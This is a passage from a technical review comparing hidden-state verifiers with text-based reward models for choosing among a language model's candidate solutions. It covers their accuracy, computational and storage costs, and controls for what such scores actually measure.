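Reasoning verifiers can also use different tools for different subjects. Zhang and colleagues tested how often theirs judged individual solutions correctly outside mathematics. On programming problems, where it could run code, it was right 70.9% of the time, compared with 57.1% for Qwen3-4B. On questions that require combining facts from several sources, it could search the web for facts the generator didn't know, which a hidden-state verifier can't do. It was right 66.0% of the time on these questions, compared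 with 40.0% for Qwen3-4B.

### Combining text and hidden states

A system can combine the two kinds of verifier, but adding text to the hidden states did not help in HSRM's experiments. The combined version had an AUROC of 0.707, compared with 0.724 for hidden states alone, a difference within the variation between training runs. Li and Zhu suggest that the hidden states already provide a strong signal and that the text adds complexity without improving the choice of solution. But the text-only version was barely better than chance, so its text encoder probably had little to add. The experiments therefore don't show whether adding a good text-based verifier would help.

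Guo and colleagues combined SWIFT's scores with those of pretrained reward models in two ways. The first method takes the worse of each candidate's two ranks and picks the candidate for which that rank is best. Suppose SWIFT ranks candidate A first and candidate B second, while the reward model ranks A sixth and B third. The method picks B, because its worse rank is third and A's is sixth. The second method rescales both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1 within each problem and picks the candidate with the highest average.

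Combining SWIFT with the text models improved accuracy on GSM8K and AQuA-RAT, particularly with many candidates, but made no significant difference on MATH. Guo and colleagues think SWIFT and the text models catch different errors, and that SWIFT was already too far ahead on MATH for the text models to help. That fits the result with HSRM, where the text encoder was much the weaker of the two.

Ni and colleagues found a similar benefit for detecting wrong steps. They combined the scores of ReProbe and a PRM using a logistic regression fitted on 200 training questions. This version of ReProbe reads attention weights and logits instead of hidden states. Adding it to Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800k raised PR-AUC from 0.586 to 0.613 on MATH and from 0.613 to 0.674 on GSM8K. The researchers attribute the gain to combining the PRM's outside knowledge with the generator's internal confidence. However, combining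 two imperfect scores often helps even when both come from the same kind of source, so the gain may have a simpler cause. Pairing two PRMs would help separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't report that test.

In another test, the PRM checked only the steps where ReProbe was uncertain. This avoided about 56% of the PRM's evaluations on MATH and 31% on ProofNet, and it detected wrong steps about as well as running the PRM on every step.

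## Counting parameters, computation and storage

Papers on hidden-state verifiers usually report savings in parameters or arithmetic operations, and both figures are very large. The savings for a whole system are smaller, because it also has to run the generator, extract its hidden states, and collect training data.

### Operations per candidate

A language model's computation is mostly multiplying numbers by its weights and adding up the products. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the model performs roughly two operations per parameter per token. This estimate leaves out the attention step's comparisons between positions, which are a small part of the computation for texts of a few hundred tokens.

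The process reward model (PRM) in the HSRM experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, has about 7.6 billion parameters, so reading a 500-token solution takes 2 × 7.6 billion × 500 = 7.6 trillion operations. HSRM has 2.1 million parameters and processes one vector per reasoning step, so if the same solution has ten steps, it takes 2 × 2.1 million × 10 = 42 million operations. The PRM needs about 180,000 times as many operations because it has about 3,600 times as many parameters and reads 50 tokens for every vector that HSRM processes. This agrees with the "roughly five orders of magnitude" that Li and Zhu report.

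A verifier with fewer parameters can still need more operations. SWIFT has 270,338 parameters on Llama 3.1 8B, about an eighth as many as HSRM, but it uses them at every token. For 500 tokens it needs 270 million operations, six times as many as HSRM. Eurus-7B, one of the text-based reward models SWIFT was compared with, needs about 26,000 times as many as SWIFT. Guo, Wu and Yu (2025) measured time and operations per solution in *Reward Inside the Model*, which describes SWIFT under an earlier name. SWIFT needed orders of magnitude less of each than the text models.

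LiLaVe does almost no multiplication. It passes each of 80 vectors through 30 decision trees, with at most ten threshold tests per tree, so scoring a solution takes at most 24,000 comparisons.

Parameter counts can also overstate the computation a text-based verifier needs, because the lookup table that turns tokens into vectors has many parameters but needs no multiplication. EORM, the small text-based verifier that HSRM usually beat, has 53.4 million parameters, two layers and vectors of 768 numbers. A standard Transformer layer of width d has about 12d² weights, which gives about 14.2 million for two layers of this width. That leaves about 39 million parameters, nearly three quarters of the total, for the table. This would be enough for a vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens, a common size.

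This is an estimate, since Li and Zhu don't list EORM's components. They also trained a version with 2.6 million parameters and vectors of 256 numbers. That version is too small to hold a table for 51,000 tokens, so it at least must have used a smaller vocabulary. If the estimate for the larger version is right, EORM has about 7 times as many working parameters as HSRM, compared with 25 times as many in total. It needs about 14 billion operations per solution, over 300 times as many as HSRM but 500 times fewer than the PRM. A text-based verifier can therefore also need very little computation, and HSRM's advantage over EORM is mostly in accuracy.

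### The saving in a whole system

The generator has to write every candidate whichever verifier scores it. Under the same rule, a generator with 14 billion parameters uses 14 trillion operations to write 500 tokens. With the PRM, each candidate takes 21.6 trillion operations to write and score, so replacing the PRM with HSRM reduces computation by 35%. The same amount of computation would then be enough for 12 candidates instead of 8.

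The saving is larger with smaller generators:

| Generator | PRM's share of all operations | Candidates for the price of 8 with the PRM |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 82% | 43 |
| 4B | 66% | 23 |
| 8B | 49% | 15 |
| 14B | 35% | 12 |

Piotrowski and colleagues also note in discussing LiLaVe that if the verifier and the generator are about the same size, eliminating the verifier's computation can make the whole process at most twice as fast.

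More candidates are only worth having if the verifier can use them. Li and Zhu tested this by giving the same trained HSRM larger pools to choose from. The table shows the percentage of problems on which its choice was correct:

| Dataset | Generator | 8 candidates | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.7B | 84.8 | 84.3 | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| GSM8K | 4B | 91.5 | 92.6 | 93.1 | 92.6 |
| GSM8K | 8B | 93.8 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 95.0 |
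| GSM8K | 14B | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.9 | 95.8 |
| MATH-500 | 1.7B | 75.3 | 76.1 | 75.0 | 76.5 |
| MATH-500 | 4B | 86.0 | 86.3 | 86.2 | 86.8 |
| MATH-500 | 8B | 85.3 | 85.8 | 85.3 | 86.0 |
| MATH-500 | 14B | 87.9 | 87.8 | 87.6 | 87.9 |

With the 14B generator, going from 8 candidates to 16 made no difference on either dataset, so the four extra candidates allowed by dropping the PRM would probably add nothing. With the 1.7B generator, the budget would allow 43 candidates, but accuracy was slightly lower at 32 than at 8 on both datasets. Accuracy rose fairly steadily only with the 4B and 8B generators on GSM8K, by about one point. It makes more sense to keep 8 candidates and use less of the budget.

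Li and Zhu plot accuracy against the computation used for verification and find that HSRM has the best combination of the two. The plot covers only GSM8K, where HSRM nearly matches the PRM. On AIME, where the PRM is clearly more accurate, a user would have to decide whether the extra accuracy is worth the extra computation. The plot also leaves out the computation used to generate solutions, which makes the relative difference between the verifiers look larger than it is for the whole system.

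Verifiers that write out their reasoning use far more computation than PRMs. The AgentV-RL verifier has 4 billion parameters and uses about 8,300 tokens per candidate, which takes about 66 trillion operations. That is nearly five times what the 14B generator uses to write a 500-token candidate, so removing such a verifier would cut the total computation for generation and verification by more than 80%.

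### Operations and waiting time

A PRM delays the user less than its operation count suggests. A generator has to write its tokens one after another, but a verifier that only reads receives the whole solution at once and can process all its tokens in parallel.

The difference matters because a GPU has to load the model's weights from memory each time it runs the model. When it writes a single token, loading takes much longer than the arithmetic. A realistic data-centre GPU might load 3 trillion bytes and perform 400 trillion operations per second. At two bytes per weight, a 14B generator takes up 28 GB, so loading it takes about 9 milliseconds. Writing 500 tokens requires 500 loads, which take 4.7 seconds in total. Eight candidates written side by side can share each load, so they take about as long as one.

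The PRM can read all eight in a single pass, which takes 61 trillion operations and 0.15 seconds. In this example, the PRM accounts for 35% of the operations but only 3% of the waiting time.

The two shares get closer on a busy server. When it generates many users' solutions at once, each load of the weights serves more tokens, so arithmetic takes up more of the time. With these figures, arithmetic and loading take equally long at about 130 simultaneous solutions. Beyond that point, the PRM takes up about 35% of the GPU's time, so removing it lets the same hardware serve roughly 50% more users. A provider with a busy server therefore gains much more from a hidden-state verifier than someone running one problem at a time.

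Piotrowski and colleagues timed both kinds of verifier on solutions to the 1,319 GSM8K test questions. An 8-billion-parameter text verifier took nearly 20 minutes on an NVIDIA GH200, a powerful data-centre GPU. LiLaVe took about 3.4 seconds on a laptop's ordinary processor, roughly 350 times faster. Some of that gap probably comes from the software. At 500 tokens per solution, the text verifier needs about 10.6 quadrillion operations for the whole set, which the GPU in the example above would finish in under half a minute. The code probably left the GPU idle for much of the 20 minutes, perhaps by scoring solutions one at a time.

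A text-based verifier also takes up GPU memory. At two bytes per weight, the PRM's weights need about 15 GB, EORM's need 107 MB, and HSRM's need 4 to 7 MB. If the generator and the PRM don't both fit on one GPU, the operator needs a second GPU or has to keep swapping the models in and out, which is slow. Even if both fit, the PRM uses memory that could otherwise hold more candidates in progress.

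### Storing the hidden states

Small scorers can require very large files. On Llama 3.1 8B, SWIFT reads 33 vectors of 4,096 numbers for each token. At two bytes per number, saving all of them for a 500-token solution takes 33 × 4,096 × 2 × 500 bytes, or about 135 MB. SWIFT's 48,000 training solutions for one dataset would take up 6.5 terabytes. The table compares this with other designs, assuming vectors of 4,096 numbers throughout:

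| Verifier | Vectors per solution | Storage per solution | Training solutions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWIFT, all layers | 16,500 | 135 MB | 48,000 | 6.5 TB |
| SWIFT, four layers | 2,000 | 16 MB | 48,000 | 0.8 TB |
| LiLaVe | 80 | 0.66 MB | 5,000 | 3.3 GB |
| HSRM | 10 | 0.08 MB | 32,000 | 2.6 GB |

HSRM's ten step vectors take about 41 kB with Qwen3-1.7B, whose vectors are half as long as Llama 3.1 8B's. HSRM processes at most 100 vectors per solution, which keeps storage manageable even when the generator produces long reasoning. Saving the hidden states from every layer and token of Llama 3.1 8B would take 2.7 GB for 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

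SWIFT doesn't need this storage once it is trained. Its score is a sum of gated rewards divided by a sum of gates, so a program can compute the reward and gate for each token as the generator produces it, add them to two running totals and discard the vectors. This takes about 540,000 operations per token, compared with 16 billion for the generator. LiLaVe uses only the last 16 tokens, so a program can store just the vectors for the 16 most recent ones.

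Training is harder because SWIFT's weights keep changing, so it needs the vectors again on every pass through the data. Instead of storing them, one can run the saved text through the generator again each time. For 48,000 solutions of 500 tokens, this takes about 380 quadrillion operations, or 16 minutes on the GPU in the example if it runs at full speed. Reading the 6.5 terabytes of stored vectors from a disk at 3 GB per second would take 36 minutes, so recomputing them may be faster. Using only four layers makes storage more practical and reduces accuracy only slightly.

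### Getting hidden states out of the serving software

Obtaining hidden states takes no extra computation only if the software running the generator can return them. Programs built to serve language models return text and often token probabilities. They also cache the keys and values that the attention steps compute from the hidden states, which saves work on later tokens, but they normally discard the hidden states themselves as soon as the next layer has used them. Guo and colleagues generated their solutions with vLLM, which is designed for fast serving, and with Hugging Face's Transformers, a more flexible research library that can return the hidden states of every layer.

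An operator with a fast serving program needs a version that can export hidden states, or has to change the code. The changed code could copy the chosen vectors out as the generator runs, or it could run the scorer alongside the generator on the GPU and return only the score, which avoids moving large vectors.

Piotrowski and colleagues warn that extracting hidden states from many samples "may cause a significant slowdown in practical settings". They don't measure the slowdown, and their timing of LiLaVe starts after extraction. Li and Zhu count zero extra passes through the generator, which is correct if the software saves the hidden states during generation, but they don't report how long saving them takes. Neither paper shows how much faster a complete system runs.

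The fallback is to generate the text with the fast program, then run it through the same generator again in software that returns hidden states. This second pass is much faster than generating the text, but it can cancel the computation saved by not running the PRM. For a 500-token solution, a 14B generator needs 14 trillion operations for the second pass, nearly twice the PRM's 7.6 trillion. A 1.7B generator needs only 1.7 trillion.

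### A new training set for every generator

A text-based verifier can score solutions from any generator, while a hidden-state verifier needs new training data for each one. HSRM uses 32,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K. With a 14B generator and 500 tokens per solution, writing them takes about 450 quadrillion operations. Training the scorer takes very little computation by comparison. Each training step takes about six operations per parameter for each input vector, because calculating the weight changes takes about twice as many operations as computing the score. If every step uses all 64 solutions to each of its eight problems, the full 1,000 steps take about 100 trillion operations, fewer than the generator needs to write eight solutions.

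The number of candidates a system must score before HSRM has saved as many operations as its training set cost is

training solutions × (generator parameters / verifier parameters).

With the 14B generator and the PRM, HSRM breaks even after 32,000 × 14 / 7.6, or about 59,000 candidates. At eight candidates per problem, that is about 7,400 problems. With the 1.7B generator, it is about 900. HSRM's GSM8K test covered only 819 problems. Having the PRM score all the 14B generator's candidates for those problems would have taken about a ninth of the operations needed to create HSRM's training set. A popular service would pass the break-even point quickly. In GPU time, the break-even point may come later, because writing the training solutions is slower per operation than reading candidates.

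The training solutions also need labels, and every new subject needs its own problems with known answers. Any change to the generator's weights can alter its hidden states, so an operator who updates the generator should at least retest the old scorer and may have to retrain it.

Guo and colleagues acknowledge that SWIFT needs separate training for each generator but call the overhead negligible compared with training the generator. That comparison is reasonable for a company that trains its own models. Someone who downloads both the generator and the verifier trains neither, so for them creating a new training set is real extra work.

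The SWIFT paper also emphasizes how little data the method needs. SWIFT uses 48,000 solutions per dataset, while the text-based Skywork model used 80,000 pairs of responses and UltraRM-13B used 750,000 pairs. But covering three generators on three mathematics datasets takes nine SWIFT training sets, or 432,000 solutions, which is more than Skywork's 160,000 responses. Text-based verifiers sometimes need new data for each generator too. Piotrowski and colleagues cite earlier evidence that these verifiers do not transfer well between generators, and the fine-tuned version of Eurus in the SWIFT experiments also needed new solutions for each generator and dataset.

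One way to avoid a new training set for each generator is to run every generator's solutions through the same model. Piotrowski and colleagues generated solutions with Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, ran them through Llama 3.1 8B, and scored them with the LiLaVe trained for Llama. Averaged over five mathematics datasets, the pooled AUROC was 0.854, compared with 0.858 for a LiLaVe trained on Phi's own hidden states, so a scorer trained for one model can apparently score another model's solutions. But Llama has to process every solution, so this setup takes about as much computation to run as a text-based verifier of the same size. Its advantage over fine-tuning such a verifier is that LiLaVe's decision trees take only about 15 minutes to train on an ordinary processor.

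### Drawing fewer samples

Scoring a solution takes less computation than generating one, and the score can also reduce the amount of generation by showing which problems need more than one attempt. Piotrowski and colleagues use a score this way in a method they call conditional majority voting. The generator writes one solution at temperature zero, and LiLaVe scores it. If the score is above a threshold, the system returns that solution. Otherwise it draws n more solutions at temperature 1 and takes a majority vote.

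If a fraction f of the questions score below the threshold, the model generates an average of 1 + f × n solutions per question. With f = 0.3 and n = 16, that is 5.8 solutions, compared with 16 for voting on every question. However, a wrong first answer with a high score never goes to a vote. Piotrowski and colleagues tested values of n from 1 to 256 with several thresholds on simple linear equations and GSM-Symbolic. At lower budgets, conditional voting was more accurate than ordinary voting with the same total number of solutions. The best combination of n and threshold changed with the budget, so an operator would have to tune both on separate validation problems.

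A score that mainly reflects difficulty is useful here because the system is deciding which questions should get more computation. The relevant measure is pooled AUROC, and LiLaVe's was between 0.78 and 0.93 on the five datasets. However, its best-of-n choice became less accurate than ordinary majority voting as the number of samples grew. HSRM's scores have no common scale across questions, so they would need calibration before a system could compare them with a threshold.

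The same paper uses the score to decide when the generator should correct itself. In conditional self-correction, the generator writes one solution and is prompted for another only if LiLaVe's score is low. The second prompt states that the first answer is wrong. On average, the generator writes between one and two solutions per question. Asking for a correction every time reduced accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points, because the generator replaced many correct answers with wrong ones. Correcting only low-scoring solutions gave large gains on linear equations and on a harder version of GSM-Symbolic, and small gains on the other two datasets. The best threshold ranged from 0.41 to 0.81. Piotrowski and colleagues appear to have chosen it using the same results they report, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated.

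Neither strategy requires a hidden-state verifier. With an 8B generator, scoring the first solution with the PRM takes about as many operations as generating another solution. In the example above, this would raise the average computation per question from the equivalent of 5.8 solutions to about 6.8, still far below 16. Scoring with hidden states instead adds almost no computation, but most of the saving comes from stopping early.

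Counting solutions ignores the delay from drawing them in stages, since independent candidates can run in parallel. Jacobson and colleagues include this delay in a rule with at most two batches. After the first batch, the rule finds the best reward and estimates u, the share of all possible responses to that prompt that would score lower. If a second batch has N responses, the expected rise in u is

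N/(N + 1) − u + u^(N+1)/(N + 1).

With u = 0.9 and N = 10, the expected rise is 0.038. With u = 0.99, it is only 0.0005, so another batch is rarely worthwhile. The rule draws the second batch only if the expected rise is greater than the total penalty, which is the sum of a penalty for each response and a penalty for each second of waiting. Suppose these penalties are 0.001 per response and 0.004 per second. For u = 0.9, a second batch of ten that takes 3 seconds has a total penalty of 0.022 and is worth drawing, while one that takes 10 seconds has a total penalty of 0.05 and is not.

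The rule predicts the second batch's time from how long the first one took. Besides the number of responses, latency depends on other users' requests, which can slow each token or make a new request wait, and on the longest response, which delays the whole batch and tends to be longer in a larger batch. Much of this delay persists for a few seconds, so a slow first batch suggests that the next will be slow too.

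Jacobson and colleagues tested the rule in simulations with four generators, three text-based reward models and two sets of general prompts, and measured how much it saved when it reached the same reward as best-of-40. When waiting time wasn't counted, the rule saved 10% of the responses; it would have saved 25% if it had known u exactly. When a second of waiting counted as much as 100 responses, the saving was 28% if the server's latency grew in proportion to batch size, 2.6% if about half of the latency did, and zero if batch size didn't affect latency. The simulations favour the rule, because their latencies varied widely and the first batch predicted the second as well as possible. On a server with spare capacity, drawing all the candidates at once is about as good.

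The rule could use a hidden-state score, although nobody has tested that combination. It compares rewards only within a prompt, so HSRM's lack of a common scale across prompts would not be a problem. For mathematics, though, Jacobson and colleagues note that the transformation to u optimises relative rank on each prompt, whereas the aim is a correct answer. One candidate would rank highest even if all of them were wrong.

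### When each kind of verifier is cheaper

A hidden-state verifier takes less computation than a text-based verifier if the operator controls the generator, can store the vectors during generation and expects to use the same model for thousands of similar problems. The saving is greatest if the generator is small compared with the text-based verifier, or if the server is busy. On an idle machine with a large generator, the user would hardly notice the difference.

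A text-based verifier needs fewer resources for a single evaluation of a few hundred problems, or for a system that has several generators or updates its generator often. It may be the only choice if the generator is available only through a commercial interface. If the generator would have to process each solution again to recover the hidden states, a text-based verifier smaller than the generator needs fewer operations and no new training set.

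On hard problems, the comparison also has to include accuracy. With the 14B generator on AIME, HSRM's choice was correct on 21.7% of the problems. Using the PRM instead raises the total operations by 54%, so the PRM's choice would have to be correct on 33.5% to give as many correct answers per operation. But avoiding a wrong answer may matter far more to the user than saving computation, and then a smaller improvement would justify the PRM.

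An operator could also use HSRM and the PRM together. If HSRM narrowed eight candidates from a 14B generator to two and the PRM read only those, the PRM's share of the operations would fall from 35% to 12%. CLUE had better results discarding weak candidates than choosing a single winner, which suggests that hidden states may suit the first step.

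## Testing what the score measures

A hidden-state verifier can pick good candidates even if its score has little to do with the quality of the reasoning. The score might depend on a solution's length or on the generator's confidence in it, in which case a much simpler program could rank the candidates just as well. To check for this, researchers have to compare the verifier with scores that use only these simpler signals.

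### Computation, not extra information

The model's weights, the prompt and the text together determine the hidden states. Random sampling affects only which tokens the generator writes, so rerunning the finished text recovers the same vectors, apart from small rounding differences. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, collected hidden states this way, by cutting finished solutions at a chosen point and running the remaining text back through the model.

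The generator's hidden states are h = f_θ(x, y), where x is the problem, y the solution and θ the generator's weights. Anyone who has all three can calculate h, so h can't contain information about correctness that they lack. This follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can't increase the information it carries about something else. On a mathematics exercise, the problem and the final answer already determine whether the answer is right, so a reader with unlimited computing power could check it by solving the problem.

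Computation can make the information in a solution's text easier to use, although it can't add to the total. Suppose a solution ends with 37 × 43 = 1,591. A classifier that adds up a weight for each digit in the text can't check multiplications in general. But if a network has already computed the difference between the written product and the true one, checking whether that difference is zero is enough. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) defines a model's knowledge of a verdict only as the extent to which a linear classifier can predict the verdict from the hidden states.

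A hidden-state verifier has no more information than a reader that has the text and the generator's weights, because that reader could compute the same hidden states. The verifier's only advantage is that they have already been computed. A reader without the weights can't work out, for example, the generator's exact token probabilities or whether the generator has memorised a certain fact. Another language model might still compute equally useful vectors from the same text with its own weights, but that has to be tested by experiment.

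There are four main rival explanations for a good score, each with its own control:

| What the score might reflect | Control |
|---|---|
| the difficulty of the problem | compare only candidates for the same problem |
| visible features, such as length or a missing answer | train a scorer on those features alone |
| the generator's output probabilities | rank candidates by those probabilities |
| what any capable model would compute from the text | train the same scorer on another model's hidden states |

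### Problem difficulty

A probe can reach a high AUROC using only information from the prompt. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, trained a probe to predict whether Qwen3-4B would solve a programming task, using the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code. The model solved 178 of the 444 tasks on its first attempt, and the probe predicted which ones with an AUROC of 0.881 on tasks held out from training.

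Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, so task difficulty varied somewhat with length. To remove this effect, Di Cicco fitted each of the vector's 2,560 numbers as a straight-line function of prompt length and subtracted the fitted value. The probe's AUROC fell only to 0.842. However, length is a small part of what makes a programming task hard. A baseline that used the tasks' easy, medium and hard labels would have been a stronger test, but the paper doesn't report one.

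This probe is useless for best-of-N because it gives the same score to all candidates for a task, which share a prompt, as in the earlier example of the easy and the hard question. Its score could still help decide how many candidates to sample.

Kirin tested hidden states from slightly later, after the model has started reasoning but before it has given an answer. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning it runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. It answered logic questions that give facts and rules and ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown. The probe used the hidden states from the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the solution, and Kirin left out solutions that had already stated an answer by then.

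On the first set of about 600 questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the log-probabilities of the same tokens. Kirin then generated 1,164 more questions, all from the harder end of the range, and added six simple facts about each question to the baseline, including the length of the proof and the number of rules. With these facts, the baseline predicted success about as well as the probe did, with an AUROC of 0.681 compared with 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, but the 95% interval for the improvement over the baseline ran from −0.006 to 0.109.

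The probe still favored correct solutions when the question was held constant. Kirin tested it on 73 pairs of one correct and one incorrect solution to the same question, drawn from 43 questions that the probe had not been trained on. The probe gave the correct solution the higher score in 74% of the pairs (95% interval, 64% to 83%), compared with 52% for the baseline. Differences in difficulty between questions can't explain this result.

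The remaining signal may come from how early the model gives its final answer. In 185 of the 237 pairs in the second set, the incorrect solution gave its final answer earlier than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the 52 others. It therefore seems to detect, from the first 48 tokens, that a solution will reach a wrong answer early. Kirin ran this check after seeing the main result, so it needs to be confirmed on new data.

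A simple classifier based on word frequencies in the same tokens ranked 75% of the 73 pairs correctly, about the same as the probe, so the signal was also present in the text. On GSM8K, the probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly, with an interval from 45% to 61%. The within-question result may be specific to the logic task, or the effect on GSM8K may be too small to detect with this many pairs.

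### Features anyone can see

Villuri and colleagues found that a scorer with no access to hidden states can beat a probe. They asked small Qwen3 models to write the conclusion of a logical argument, and two large language models judged whether each conclusion was correct. With the 4-billion-parameter model, a baseline using ten visible features, such as length, format and completeness, had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. Combining them gave no improvement. The models often failed by writing fragments or half of a conclusion, so most errors were obvious without checking the logic.

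The results also depended on the labels. At first the researchers marked an answer as correct if it contained the right keywords. With these labels, the visible features had an AUROC of 0.870 and the probe 0.856, even on types of argument that were not in the training data. But anything that tracks an answer's wording can predict whether it contains certain keywords, so a probe trained on these labels would largely have learned the keyword rule. Under the judges' strict verdicts, the share of answers marked correct fell from 15.7% to 5.5%.

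Solutions to mathematics problems have a similar weakness when some never reach an answer. Kirin used a probe to choose among four finished solutions to each logic question. On 39 questions with both correct and incorrect solutions, the probe chose a correct one 34 times, against an expected 23 for random choice. A selector chose correctly 35 times using only a solution's length, whether it had a final-answer line and whether it had hit the token limit. In 34 of the 39 groups, at least one solution had no usable answer, and avoiding it was often enough to choose a correct one.

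Kirin then resampled until all four solutions to each question had a usable answer. On 32 questions with both correct and incorrect solutions, the probe chose a correct one 27 times, the visible features 24 times, and random choice would have done so about 21 times. The probe may have had a real advantage over the visible features, but a difference of three questions is too small to tell. The same check would be worth running on SWIFT, whose labels count a solution as incorrect if it reaches the token limit before giving an answer.

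A stricter control compares correct and incorrect candidates that look almost the same. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) did this for diffusion language models, which start from partly masked text and revise it over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. They made small edits to programs, such as changing "<" to "<=", and compared versions that passed the tests with versions that failed after the same kind of edit. A probe on DiffuCoder-7B separated passing from failing versions with an AUROC of 0.670 on one benchmark and 0.692 on another.

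These programs barely differ in length or style, so the probe must have responded to something closer to what the code does. The AUROC was lower than the 0.842 that a similar probe reached on the model's own attempts. That may be because one-character errors are harder to detect, or because part of the 0.842 came from coarser differences between programs.

Villuri and colleagues also removed the problem from the probe's input, a control that would be easy to apply to best-of-N. In a second experiment, described below, their probe judged whether a conclusion followed from a list of premises. Its AUROC was 0.962 with the premises and 0.817 without them, so much of its performance came from how plausible the conclusion looked by itself. For errors that negated a true conclusion, the AUROC without the premises was 0.933. For errors that swapped the roles of two things in a sentence, it was 0.592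 without the premises and 0.915 with them, so the probe did depend on the argument for these errors.

Running each solution through the generator without the problem statement could test a verifier for mathematics in the same way. This would not remove all information about the problem, because a solution usually restates parts of it. But if the within-problem AUROC stayed the same, the score would probably reflect how the solution is written more than whether it answers the question.

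### The generator's own probabilities

Anyone can see a solution's text and visible features, while its output probabilities come from the generator. These signals take almost no extra work to collect, so a hidden-state verifier should beat them by enough to justify its training. HSRM's average lead over the best untrained score was only 0.6 points.

Miglani and colleagues compared a hidden-state probe with scores computed from the model's own predictions, using attempts at the same programming problem. Before training the probe, they subtracted the average hidden state for each problem, which removes anything that all the problem's candidates share. With DiffuCoder, the within-problem AUROC was 0.842 for the probe and 0.838 for a score based on the entropy of the model's predictions. With Qwen2.5-Coder, which writes from left to right, it was 0.677 for the probe and 0.703 for the log-probability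 of the solution.

The comparison slightly favoured the probe, because the researchers picked its best layer using the same data they used to measure performance. It also covered only 19 problems for DiffuCoder and 56 for Qwen2.5-Coder. Still, neither result shows a clear benefit from looking beyond the output probabilities.

The generator's probabilities can also be used by asking the model whether a candidate is right. Villuri and colleagues gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, 1,200 conclusions to check, half of them valid. It answered "yes" every time, so it was right half the time. A probe on its hidden states had an AUROC of 0.964 on types of argument absent from the probe's training data. Judging by these two figures alone, the model seemed to compute the right verdict internally but fail to report it.

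But most of the information about validity was already in the model's output. Ranking the conclusions by their margin, which is the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no", gave an AUROC of 0.887 with no training. The model answers "yes" whenever the margin is above zero, and here every margin was. If a valid conclusion has a margin of 4 and an invalid one has a margin of 2, the model accepts both, even though the margin ranks them correctly. Moving the threshold from zero to a value fitted on other arguments raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

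The difference between the margin and the probe became very small in larger models:

| Qwen3 model | Answers correct | AUROC of the margin | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 |
| 4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 |
| 8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 |

At 8B, 113 of the model's 1,200 responses contained neither "yes" nor "no", so the drop in correct answers has little to do with the model's judgment. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is available from the logits.

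Best-of-N needs only a ranking, so a badly placed threshold would do no harm. A system could add a short question to the end of each candidate, asking the generator whether the solution is correct, and return the candidate with the largest margin. If the keys and values are still cached, this requires processing only a few extra tokens. Li and Zhu did not include this score among the untrained scores they compared with HSRM.

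Hidden states may be more useful when the model has only partly worked out the answer. In another task, Villuri and colleagues described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether it would end at a certain position. The wrong positions were the right answers to other questions, so the position alone did not show whether it was correct. With two or three moves, the AUROC was 0.587 for the 0.6B model's margin and 0.704 for the probe. With four to six moves, both were close to chance, at 0.538 and 0.581. The probe therefore had its largest advantage when the model could work out part of the answer but not reliably finish. Hard mathematics problems might be similar, although a written solution gives the model more room to calculate than a one-word answer does.

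### What another model would compute

Even a score that beats all these baselines might not depend on the generator's own states, because another model reading the same solution could detect the same mistakes.

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that read text judge their own answers better than another model does. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, were correct. Each model judged its own answers and the other's, and Qwen was better than Llama at judging both sets. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it scored 83.5% on the exam and Llama scored 78.3%.

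They then removed the answers, so that each model had to predict success from the question alone. Knowing the right answer should help less here. The two models were about equally good at predicting either model's success, with no noticeable advantage on their own answers.

Answers from other models were also useful as training data. A Qwen3-8B model trained on answers from eight models predicted whether Llama 3.1 8B's answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 when trained on Llama's answers alone. The eight-model training set was about eight times as large, which may explain the gain. But if correctness depended mainly on quirks of one model, the other models' answers should have helped less.

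In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's own hidden states predict its correctness better than other models' hidden states do. They used probes to predict whether each of three models of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, would answer a question correctly. One probe used the model's own states at the end of the question, and others used the states that different models computed for the same question. On the full test sets, the model's own states had no consistent advantage.

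Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models hid a difference. Two models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics questions, so a probe on Llama's states could predict Gemma's success fairly well by predicting Llama's. To remove this shortcut, they tested the probes, without retraining them, only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

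On these questions, a model's own states gave better predictions for facts but not for mathematics. The advantage for facts was about 5%, but this is not five points of AUROC. It is the share of the distance to a perfect AUROC that a model's own states close:

(own AUROC − best other AUROC) / (1 − best other AUROC).

For Gemma on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the AUROC was 0.034 higher with its own states than with the best other model's, which closed 6.8% of the distance to a perfect score. These figures imply AUROCs of about 0.53 and 0.50, so neither score was much better than chance. At the best layer, the difference rose to 0.081, but Gemma's AUROC was still only about 0.56. The advantage increased in the deeper layers, which Ashuach and colleagues think reflects each model's retrieval of facts from memory.

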